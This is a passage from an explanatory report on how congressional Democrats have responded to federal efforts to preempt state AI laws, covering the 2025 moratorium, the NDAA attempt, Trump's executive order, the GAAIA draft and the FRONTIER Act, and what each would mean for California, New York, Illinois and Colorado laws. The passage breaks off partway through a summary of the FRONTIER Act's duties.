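# Congressional Democrats on Federal Preemption of State AI Laws

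## What preemption would do to state AI laws

In the United States, most of the binding rules written specifically for artificial intelligence are state laws. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, while California, New York, Illinois, Colorado and other states have legislated on catastrophic risk, training data, the labeling of synthetic media and automated decisions about people. Since 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and President Trump have tried several times to stop states from enforcing such laws or passing more. Democrats in Congress have mostly opposed these attempts, but they disagree about what should happen instead. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group looking for compromise with Republicans and another pressing for sweeping regulation. Much of the disagreement is about which state AI laws, existing or future,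 they would let federal law displace.

### The terms of the dispute

Preemption means that federal law, which the Constitution makes supreme, displaces state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by writing into a statute which ones it displaces. Courts also find preemption that no statute states, for instance where a company could not obey both the state and the federal law. The fight over AI mostly concerns express preemption, so a few words in a bill can determine whether a state can still enforce its law. Courts usually decide this in a lawsuit. A state attorney general sues a company or threatens to, the company argues that federal law displaces the state law, and a judge compares the two texts.

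A moratorium bars states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a set period, whether or not federal rules replace them. It can therefore leave a subject with no state or federal rules until it expires.

When Congress writes its own rules, it has to decide whether states may go further. A federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed, such as the federal minimum wage, which is lower than the minimum in many states. A federal ceiling is a national standard that states may not exceed. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the federal law on commercial email, came close to a pure ceiling. It displaced state laws that specifically regulated commercial email, including a stricter California law that was about to take effect, but kept state laws against false or deceptive messages. Such an exception is called a savings clause, a passage in a federal act that lists the state laws it leaves in force,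 and its breadth can matter more than the breadth of the ban on state laws that it qualifies.

A sunset is a date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it. When preemption expires, the state laws it blocked probably revive without a new vote in the state legislature. The Supreme Court treated state insolvency laws that way in *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), after Congress repealed the federal bankruptcy act that had suspended them. A sunset therefore makes preemption less drastic, though three years is a long time in AI and Congress can extend the date.

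### Existing laws, future laws and the choice of verb

The verbs in a federal act largely determine whether it preempts existing state laws (those enacted before it takes effect), future state laws (those passed afterwards), or both.

A ban on enforcing state AI laws leaves existing statutes on the books but prevents officials from applying them. It can also block enforcement of laws that states pass later. A ban on adopting state AI laws affects only future ones. California would keep its law on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, but a state that had not yet acted could not adopt a similar law. States that acted early would therefore keep their strict rules, while other states would have none.

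Federal preemption efforts have addressed both new state AI laws and existing ones. Trump's executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to consider attaching conditions to grants. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) describes the two possible conditions, which were that a state refrain from enacting AI laws or from enforcing those it already had. The Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would bar states from establishing, continuing in effect or enforcing the laws it targets, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank.

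A federal law that only bars states from adopting AI laws carries a legal risk. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order state legislatures to refrain from passing laws. A valid preemption clause has to regulate private parties, for example by giving companies a federal right to operate free of certain state rules. Older statutes that forbid states to "enact or enforce" something can meet this test because courts read them as granting such a right. A moratorium without federal rules seems more vulnerable to this challenge than federal standards that states may not exceed, though no court has ruled on an AI moratorium.

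Which state laws count as existing also depends on when Congress acts. On September 30, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, which forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or fire workers. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists it among a batch of new laws that also covers companion chatbots for minors and independent auditing of AI. A federal law protecting existing state laws and blocking future ones would have blocked the whole batch if Congress had passed it in August, but spared much of it if Congress had passed it in October. Legislatures that expect a cutoff date therefore have a reason to pass their laws quickly.

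Amendments make this harder. If a savings clause protects a 2024 statute and the state rewrites it in 2026, a court has to decide whether the rewritten version is the old law or a new one. States have already rewritten two of the laws described below.

The effect of a preemption clause also depends on which subjects it covers. A clause can target AI laws in general, only laws on model development, or only laws on a particular risk. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws do not separate development from deployment (the offering and use of a finished system). For example, a law on how companies present chatbots to the public looks like a deployment law, but it also looks like a development law if compliance requires a company to change how it trains or tests the model before release. It is then hard to predict whether the law would survive a clause that preempts only development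 laws.

### The state laws at stake

Three of the laws are frontier safety laws, which address catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, their shared template covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with revenues above $500 million a year. Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit the risk of mass death, serious injury or major property damage, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

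California's SB 53 came first, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. It mainly requires developers to publicly disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger. The law has been in effect since January 1, 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Braidwood (2026), in a guide for the compliance vendor Glacis, estimated that it covers only about five to eight developers.

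New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same design but shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. AI Law Tracker, a compliance database, lists its effective date as January 1, 2027. The Paypers reported in "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026) that the state had already opened registration for developers covered by the act.

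Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, adds a requirement for annual independent audits. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reported that the bill's sponsors modeled it on the California and New York laws. It too takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audit requirement begins in 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

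The other laws cover many companies besides the frontier developers. California's AB 2013 requires a developer that releases a new or substantially modified generative AI system in the state to publish documentation of the system's training data, including whether the datasets contain personal information, as Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026) explains. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

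California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, covers synthetic images, video and audio. Providers with more than one million monthly users must embed a hidden, machine-readable disclosure in what their systems generate, offer users a visible label, and run a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These duties began on August 2, 2026, and further ones for large platforms and camera makers follow in 2027 and 2028. The state has already amended the act through SB 1000, which became law on September 30, 2026 (CalMatters, 2026). The version before the Assembly in June would have dropped the one-million-user threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026).

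Colorado's law has changed the most. The original statute, SB 24-205 of 2024, regulated "high-risk" AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and on April 24, 2026 the Justice Department moved to join the suit, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to the National Law Review. On May 14 the governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions on jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and similar matters, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Developers must document these tools for the businesses that use them. Those businesses must notify consumers, explain adverse decisions within 30 days and, on request, provide meaningful human review.

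The new Colorado duties start on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave that date on November 20. Enforcement is less certain. A court order of April 27 paused it while xAI's suit proceeds, and legal commentators differ on what the attorney general promised not to enforce. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* applies the promise to the 2024 law, while Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) extends it to any replacement. The attorney general has also said that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, that such a statement is not binding.

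As of December 2026, the three California laws are in effect, and the New York, Illinois and Colorado laws will take effect within weeks. A federal ban on enforcement that passed before January could stop those last three before any company had to comply. A ban on adopting new state laws would affect none of the six, since all of them count as existing laws. By the Future of Privacy Forum's reading, a clause limited to model development would most affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. AB 2013 is arguably a development law too, since it concerns training data, although what it requires is publishing a document. Colorado's law would mostly survive such a clause but would be an obvious target of a broader one.

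### Why Democratic votes matter

Republicans began the 2025–2026 Congress with majorities in both chambers. A majority is enough to pass a bill in the House, but ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes three-fifths of senators, or 60 votes when every seat is full. Republicans started with 53, so even if all of them were in favor, an ordinary preemption bill needed seven more votes from Democrats or the independents who sit with them. The same threshold applies to the NDAA, the annual defense bill, to which some Republicans tried to attach preemption in late 2025. An unrelated provision can sometimes become law as part of a bill that Congress badly wants to pass, but senators who object to it still have leverage.

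Budget reconciliation is the main way around the 60-vote threshold. This special procedure caps debate on bills that carry out a budget plan, so a simple majority (51 votes, or 50 plus the vice president's) can pass them. But the Byrd rule lets any senator object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is incidental to its policy aim. Setting aside that objection takes 60 votes. A plain ban on state AI laws neither spends nor raises money, so it is hard to include in such a bill unless its drafters tie it to federal funds.

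Republicans tried this approach with the 2025 moratorium. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a reconciliation bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The ban needed only a simple majority to stay in the bill.

Reconciliation is poorly suited to passing lasting preemption with federal rules attached, so a bill that does both needs votes from both parties. Democrats can therefore bargain over preemption as well as block it. Those who want national safety rules for AI need Republican votes, and many Republicans want preemption in return. GAAIA grew out of that exchange. It pairs federal duties for developers with a preemption clause that would expire after three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

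### Timeline

- May 22, 2025: The House passes a budget bill containing the ten-year moratorium.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 to remove the moratorium.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- Early December 2025: Negotiators leave preemption out of the final NDAA.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs the executive order on state AI laws.
- December 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- January 1, 2026: SB 53 and AB 2013 take effect.
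- April 24, 2026: The Justice Department moves to join xAI's suit against Colorado's 2024 law.
- May 14, 2026: Colorado replaces that law with SB 26-189.
- June 4, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, release GAAIA.
- July 6, 2026: Pritzker signs SB 315.
- July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on frontier AI.
- August 2, 2026: The first duties under SB 942 begin.
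- September 30, 2026: Newsom signs SB 947, and SB 1000 becomes law.
- November 2026: Trahan's office proposes revisions to the FRONTIER Act.
- December 2026: New York, Illinois and Colorado enter the last month before their laws take effect.

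## The Democratic case against blocking state AI laws

In 2025, Democrats in Congress fought three attempts to block state AI laws: the moratorium in the budget bill, a provision that Republican leaders wanted in the NDAA, and Trump's executive order. Their main argument each time was much the same, that blocking state laws without federal protections in place would leave the public with very little protection. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the ranking member (senior Democrat) of the Senate Commerce Committee, was the lead Democratic negotiator in both legislative fights, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026).

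### The ten-year moratorium

The House version of the moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems," as quoted in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, which announced an open letter from 260 state legislators. GBH's *Trump is trying to ban states from regulating AI* (2025) noted an exception for policies that remove legal obstacles to AI or otherwise help its adoption, so states could still have loosened their rules.

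States could still have passed AI laws, but Cantwell's staff thought few would if they could not enforce them. Their analysis, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, listed the existing laws at risk, including California's laws on training data and AI transparency, Colorado's 2024 law, and many that few people would call AI regulation. For example, seventeen states let consumers opt out of automated profiling, and several cities ban landlords from using algorithms to set rents. The staff expected criminal laws to survive, so a state could still have prosecuted someone for spreading a sexual deepfake, but the victim might have lost the right to sue.

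Ed Markey of Massachusetts, another Democrat on the committee, attacked the provision on the Senate floor on June 3. He said Republicans were choosing "a sledgehammer over the scalpel," according to his office's *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025). He promised to challenge the House language under the Byrd rule because it had no effect on the budget. He also told Republicans he was open to a serious conversation about regulating AI. Jeff Merkley of Oregon complained the same day that Republicans would tie the hands of governors and state legislators "without any plan of their own," according to the Congressional Record.

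The Senate version, released on June 5, replaced the direct ban with a condition on federal funding. States would have had to accept the ten-year moratorium to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet access in poorly served areas. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the condition applied only to a new $500 million, but Cantwell read the text as covering the program's full $42 billion. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), she accused him of holding that money "hostage." The difference was important because far more states could afford to turn down a share of $500 million than could give up their main source of broadband funding.

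Cantwell found a Republican ally in Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. At a joint event on June 18, Cantwell said that 24 states had adopted AI laws in 2024 to "fill the gap while we are waiting for federal action," according to The Spokesman-Review's *Democrat Cantwell, Republican Blackburn voice opposition to 10-year moratorium*. Cruz replied that states such as California would take a "heavy-handed, nanny state approach" and cripple American leadership in AI.

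On June 29, Cantwell told the Senate that 17 Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties opposed the provision. She said she was always ready to legislate, but that a federal law "isn't going to happen anytime soon," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Shines a Light on the Ugly in Republicans’ Big Beautiful Bill*. Much of her case depended on that forecast, because a pause on state enforcement would have harmed the public much less if Congress had been about to pass strong rules.

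That night Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some generally applicable laws, including those on child safety online and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. The last of these mattered to Blackburn because Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects performers from AI imitations of their voices. But the exemption covered only laws that addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden." A law written to restrict AI systems burdens them more than anything else, and Cantwell argued that the condition would nullify the exemption.

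Cantwell gave robocalls as an example. Arkansas has restricted automatic dialing machines in telemarketing since 1981. Such laws treat machines differently from human callers, so in her reading they are not generally applicable and would lose the exemption. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, she called the deal "Section 230 on steroids," after the 1996 provision that generally shields online platforms from liability for users' posts. Markey called it "a wolf in sheep's clothing."

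Cantwell read the text broadly, and a court might have read it more narrowly, but the drafting problem was real. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, reached a similar conclusion because a comma before the burden condition suggested that the condition applied to every law on the list. The ELVIS Act would therefore probably have lost its protection. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* reproduces that analysis along with objections from unions, children's groups and songwriters.

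### What the 99–1 vote shows

Cantwell and Markey filed an amendment on June 30 to remove the whole provision. By the end of the day Blackburn had abandoned her deal with Cruz and joined them. The Senate adopted the joint amendment at about 4:30 the next morning.

Sources differ slightly on who sponsored it. Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee release, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, names her and Blackburn. *After Weeks of Markey Raising the Alarm, Senate Strikes AI Moratorium* (2025), from Senator Markey's office, adds Markey. *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, instead lists Blackburn, Cantwell and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and thanks Markey separately.

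Democrats have cited the 99–1 result ever since as proof that the Senate rejected the idea, but it is weaker evidence than that because the majority included Cruz, who plainly still believed in preemption. He voted to remove the moratorium after his compromise collapsed, and the only senator to vote no was Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

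Other Republicans had narrower objections. Some valued their own states' AI laws, and some disliked the risk to broadband grants, according to Axios's *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Blackburn, the clearest case, released a draft bill in March 2026 that would override at least some state AI laws, and she called for "one federal rulebook for AI," according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Her draft also included new duties for developers and protections for children, which the moratorium lacked.

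Even Cantwell said the vote would allow senators to work on "a new federal framework." The vote is good evidence that a moratorium without federal protections had almost no defenders left by the end, but it does little to show how senators would vote on preemption in exchange for such protections.

### The attempt to use the defense bill

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, revived the idea in November 2025, saying House leaders were looking to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws in the NDAA. Trump endorsed the effort the next day. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called it "a poison pill," according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

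Neither chamber's version of the NDAA had contained preemption, and Scalise published no text, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in its statement *Last Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak Into the NDAA*. Democrats therefore had to argue against a proposal they had not read, and many assumed it would resemble the summer's moratorium.

On November 20, Markey and his fellow Massachusetts senator, Elizabeth Warren, wrote to their Democratic colleagues asking them to oppose the entire defense bill if it included the moratorium (Markey and Warren, 2025). They wrote that "Democrats have direct control" over the outcome, which was true as long as enough of them withheld the votes needed to reach 60. This was a lot to ask, since senators who vote against the NDAA can be accused of voting against the military.

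In the House, the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) surveyed its members and officially opposed adding preemption or a moratorium to the bill. About 80 House Democrats signed a November 26 letter to the leaders of both chambers, which Representative Doris Matsui's office (2025) published. Matsui and Ted Lieu, both of California, were the first two signers listed, and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts also signed. They objected to using a must-pass bill to avoid committee debate. They wrote that Congress should not freeze state safeguards, "least of all when there are no meaningful federal protections in place."

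In a December 3 letter, Yvette Clarke of New York and 43 colleagues wrote that state laws would remain consumers' only recourse "unless and until Congress acts in a comprehensive manner," including on algorithmic harms and bias (Representative Clarke's office, 2025). In another letter that day, Representative Ross's office (2025) warned that a broad moratorium would wipe out existing state protections for women and girls against AI-facilitated harassment and abuse.

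Scalise had already retreated by then, telling reporters on December 2 that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, though Republicans were still looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The two letters of December 3 came too late to explain his retreat, and the earlier ones were only part of the pressure on him, since Republican governors and activists had also objected. Negotiators left preemption out of the compromise text they released later that month. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that opponents had united against preemption without a strong federal alternative, and that the industry would have to offer much more next time.

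### The executive order and the bills to stop it

Trump signed his executive order on December 11. A president cannot displace state laws simply by ordering it, so the order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), works through federal agencies and Congress:

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It can argue that they interfere with interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them.
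- The Commerce Department must identify "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws lose access, as far as federal law allows, to BEAD money for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies must consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants.
- White House advisers must draft a federal law preempting state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. Their draft may not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or the state's own purchase and use of AI.

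The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider or explain how federal rules might preempt some state requirements.

Trump presented these measures as necessary until Congress adopts a national standard. Democrats saw the lack of a federal standard as a reason not to block state laws. Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado, whose state's law the order singles out, said that Congress "can and must" pass bipartisan legislation and that states must be free to act until it does (*Bennet Statement on President Trump’s Executive Order Blocking State-Level AI Laws*, 2025).

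In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025), Cantwell criticized the order's "overly broad preemption" and said it would leave consumers "without any protection" against AI-powered fraud and deepfakes. That was an exaggeration, since the order repealed no state law and ordinary fraud laws still applied. She also called for a bipartisan national framework.

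Markey introduced the *States’ Right to Regulate AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), S. 3557, on December 17 with ten cosponsors. Its single operative sentence bars the use of federal funds to "implement, administer, or enforce" Trump's executive order. Markey also filed it as an amendment to a spending package, according to his office's *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Block Trump’s Executive Order* (2025). A funding ban fits naturally in a spending bill, which would have been harder for Trump to veto than a standalone AI bill.

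Schatz and Chris Murphy of Connecticut introduced the *GUARDRAILS Act* in March 2026. It combines Markey's funding ban with a repeal. The order would have "no force or effect," and agencies could not spend money carrying it out. On March 20, Don Beyer of Virginia introduced *H.R. 8031*, the House version with the same two provisions, along with Lieu, Matsui and others.

In practice the bills would do almost the same thing, and they share some gaps. Both identify the order by its title and date, so Trump could arguably issue a new one under another name. The Justice Department could probably still sue states under its ordinary powers, as it did when it joined xAI's case against Colorado. Neither bill would set federal rules for AI companies or stop Congress from preempting state laws itself.

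Both also need Trump's signature or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page *States’ Right to Regulate AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists no Republican cosponsors for S. 3557 and no action after its introduction. Many Republicans agreed that states should be able to regulate AI when there are no federal standards, but Axios predicted in *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* that few would support Democratic bills to block the order.

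### Replies to the White House framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its recommendations for the federal law the order had called for. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens," a phrase similar to the one that had helped defeat the Blackburn–Cruz compromise. States would not be allowed to regulate AI development or punish developers when other people used their models unlawfully. They would keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. The proposal was narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which Cantwell's staff thought would have covered state agencies' purchases of AI. But the ban on regulating development threatened the frontier safety laws in particular.

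Markey told Congress to reject the proposal and pass his bill, which he said would "put power back into the hands of people," according to Senator Markey's office (2026). Beyer complained that the White House wanted to kill state laws "without setting even minimally acceptable federal guardrails." Lieu said that Congress was responsible for establishing a national framework and that Trump could not create laws by executive order. Schatz wrote that Congress had to get the technology right but that states "must not be penalized for acting in the public interest in the meantime," according to Senator Murphy's office.

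Cantwell was more conciliatory, telling AI & Tech Brief that the framework "identifies key areas to address" and that she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works." She had met Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, several weeks earlier to discuss the administration's plans. She did not endorse any of the framework's provisions, and she released her own framework in October 2026.

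### The complaint about a patchwork

The best Republican argument is that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow. The White House said in the executive order that start-ups suffer most, because they have fewer resources to comply, and that some state laws apply to conduct outside the state. Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes." Democrats' own figures support part of this argument. The Congressional Progressive Caucus counted about 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025. It cited the number to show that states were protecting people, but the number might also be evidence that compliance is difficult.

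Matsui, Lieu and their cosigners argued that clear rules encourage innovation by giving the public confidence in AI. They cited California's SB 53 as a law that applies to the largest companies without overburdening small developers. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, and OpenAI and Meta had responded positively.

This argument is fairly convincing for frontier safety laws, because the few companies they cover can afford lawyers and the three state laws are much alike. It is less convincing for laws on automated decisions, which can apply to a much wider range of businesses. The letter also quotes OpenAI's praise for SB 53, but in that passage the company welcomed the law as a path toward "harmonization with the federal government," which sounds more like a case for a national standard than for separate state ones.

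The letter also cites a Gallup survey in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. This finding is a good reason to regulate AI, but it does not show whether people want those rules from Congress or from their state.

Democrats have a simpler argument against a moratorium, which is that blocking state laws without replacing them does not create a federal standard, so a company that wanted consistent rules might get none. This argument is much weaker against a bill that contains serious federal duties, and Democrats then have to explain why companies should follow both federal and state rules.

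### Whether Democrats reject preemption itself

Most of these Democrats defended state authority for as long as Congress had failed to act, and Bennet, Schatz, Clarke and Beyer all said so in nearly those terms. But none of them promised to accept preemption once Congress acted. A federal standard can be a floor that states may exceed, so Cantwell could commit to developing one without agreeing to displace any state law.

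A good federal bill would resolve only some of their objections. The complaints about the Byrd rule, the defense bill and rule by executive order would not apply to a separate bill that went through committee. Careful drafting could address Cantwell's worries about robocalls and deepfakes. Strong federal protections would fill the gap that troubled nearly all of them, but a law on catastrophic risk alone would not meet Clarke's demanding test, because it would do nothing about biased hiring software.

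The objection most likely to hold even if Congress passes its own AI law is that states can respond to new problems faster. Matsui, Lieu and their cosigners called states "laboratories of democracy" and pointed to Utah, which passed an AI disclosure law in 2024 and updated it a year later to cover mental health chatbots. Even a strong federal law could miss the next such problem, which is a reason to protect future state laws as well as existing ones.

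Markey comes closest to defending state authority for its own sake, in both his bill's title and his reply to the White House. Yet he too wanted federal rules. After the 99–1 vote, he said he looked forward to working with colleagues on "responsible guardrails for AI," but he did not say whether these might replace state rules.

Trahan's record is the best evidence that a member can oppose a moratorium and still support preemption. She signed the November 2025 letter against putting a moratorium in the NDAA, and about six months later she and Obernolte released GAAIA, which includes a preemption clause. These positions are compatible because the letter's signers objected most strongly to preemption without meaningful federal protections and offered to work on "robust federal legislation." But they also refused to "undermine existing protections," and whether GAAIA would do so depends on how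 well its federal duties would protect the public compared with the state laws it displaced.

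## Democrats who backed one national standard for frontier AI

Three House Democrats, Lori Trahan, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, offered to accept some limits on state authority over frontier AI in exchange for federal rules. They released GAAIA in June 2026 and sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July, along with Obernolte and two other Republicans. The June draft would have suspended state laws on model development. The July bill covered only state laws on catastrophic risk, and the revisions Trahan announced in November would let stronger state laws stand.

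### The case for acting quickly

Trahan argued, as Cantwell had in opposing the moratorium, that states had acted because Congress had not. In a June 12 Boston Globe op-ed, which her office excerpted, she credited California, New York and Illinois with passing laws on catastrophic risk and wrote that state lawmakers had "finally spurred the early stages of a federal response." But she treated their laws as a stopgap. She compared AI to social media, where lawmakers had spent two decades "playing catch-up," and argued that each day without a federal standard put Americans at greater risk. When she released GAAIA, she had described the threats from AI as "here and growing by the day," Mitchell reported in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

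When they introduced the July bill, the three Democrats gave further arguments for it in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on." Peters wanted uniform safety standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" and warned that time to get AI policy right was running out. Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire." He admitted the bill was not perfect but wanted one that "can actually pass this Congress and get signed into law."

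The urgency is a good reason for federal rules, but not by itself for displacing state ones, since a federal floor would protect people just as quickly if Congress had the votes for it. The patchwork argument is also fairly weak, because the three frontier safety laws are so similar. Most of the case for preemption therefore depends on Subramanyam's point about what could pass. That was a reasonable judgment with Republicans running Congress and Trump in the White House, but by September the bill had only been referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

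### What "federalizing" state laws meant

GAAIA's main safety duties would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish and follow plans for dealing with catastrophic risk, report safety incidents, and hire an independent verification organization to assess them every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would have licensed these private auditors. GAAIA would have authorized $100 million a year for the center, whose current budget is $15 million.

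In the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, her staff sorted state laws by what the draft would do to them:

- **Federalize:** California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Their standards on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers would become national ones, and state attorneys general could help enforce them.
- **Preempt:** AB 2013, California's law on training data, and part of SB 942, its law on labeling synthetic media. Trahan's staff objected that AB 2013 applied to start-ups and open-source developers as well as to frontier labs. In place of mandatory labels, a federal agency would write voluntary standards.
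- **Preserve:** laws on how people deploy and use AI, general laws on subjects such as civil rights, labor and privacy, and common-law claims such as product liability.

A state can no longer enforce its own law once Congress has either "federalized" or "preempted" it. The only difference is whether a similar federal duty replaces the state law. Section 121 of the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses "Federalization" in its title and "Preemption" at the head of its operative clause. Without naming specific state laws, the section covers any that are "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model," including those already in effect. It defines development to include training a model, testing it, and deciding before release whether it meets safety thresholds. Those decisions are the main subject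 of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so their central provisions would have stopped applying.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft "would not override" the California and Illinois laws. That is true only in the loose sense that companies would have had similar duties under federal law. A few state provisions might also have survived, because Section 121 spared rules on anything that happens "upon or after" deployment. For example, a state could perhaps still have required a company to report an accident involving a model it had already released. The headline of Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) overstated the preemption, since general consumer protection laws would have stayed in force.

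State attorneys general would have kept a limited role in enforcement. Those who opted in would have received the audit reports and could have sued for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Trahan's staff argued that with several enforcers "the federal government isn't a single point of failure." But once the U.S. attorney general sued a company, no state could have brought its own case over the same violation, and any earlier state case would have been paused. An administration friendly to a company could therefore have filed a weak federal lawsuit to keep states from pursuing their own.

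Trahan's staff said Section 121's three-year sunset would force Congress to stay engaged. But the audit requirement would have expired the same day, and developers would have had up to a year to hire their first auditor. States might therefore have lost authority over model development for three years in return for about two years of federal audits.

Outside Section 121, the draft would also have displaced some state law. Victims of a catastrophe could not have sued, in state or federal court, a licensed auditor that had assessed the model unless the auditor's willful misconduct had killed or seriously injured someone.

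### Objections to the June draft

House Democrats' AI commission, which has since produced a separate plan, rejected GAAIA within hours of its release, Tech Times reported. Unless its members had seen the 269-page text beforehand, they were probably objecting more to the basic trade of state authority for a federal standard than to the drafting. Narrower preemption would not have met that objection, because it would still have limited what states could require. Labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed the draft.

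Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake" and said it would make the federal standard a ceiling instead of a floor, according to Roll Call. ARI also ran an ad campaign aimed at Trahan.

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, warned that the preemption clause would prevent states from adopting even light-touch rules on transparency and evaluation. AB 2013, a simple disclosure law, is a good example, since the draft would have overridden it without providing a replacement for smaller companies.

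In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI described GAAIA as a true but unpopular compromise. It considered the draft's federal duties a real concession by Obernolte, because he had supported the 2025 moratorium. The institute advised Congress not to pass the draft, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step."

### The narrower bill in July

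The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and then introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which reworked the parts of GAAIA that concerned the Commerce Department and left out the rest. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out duties that increase with a developer's size:

- Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents.
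- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit.
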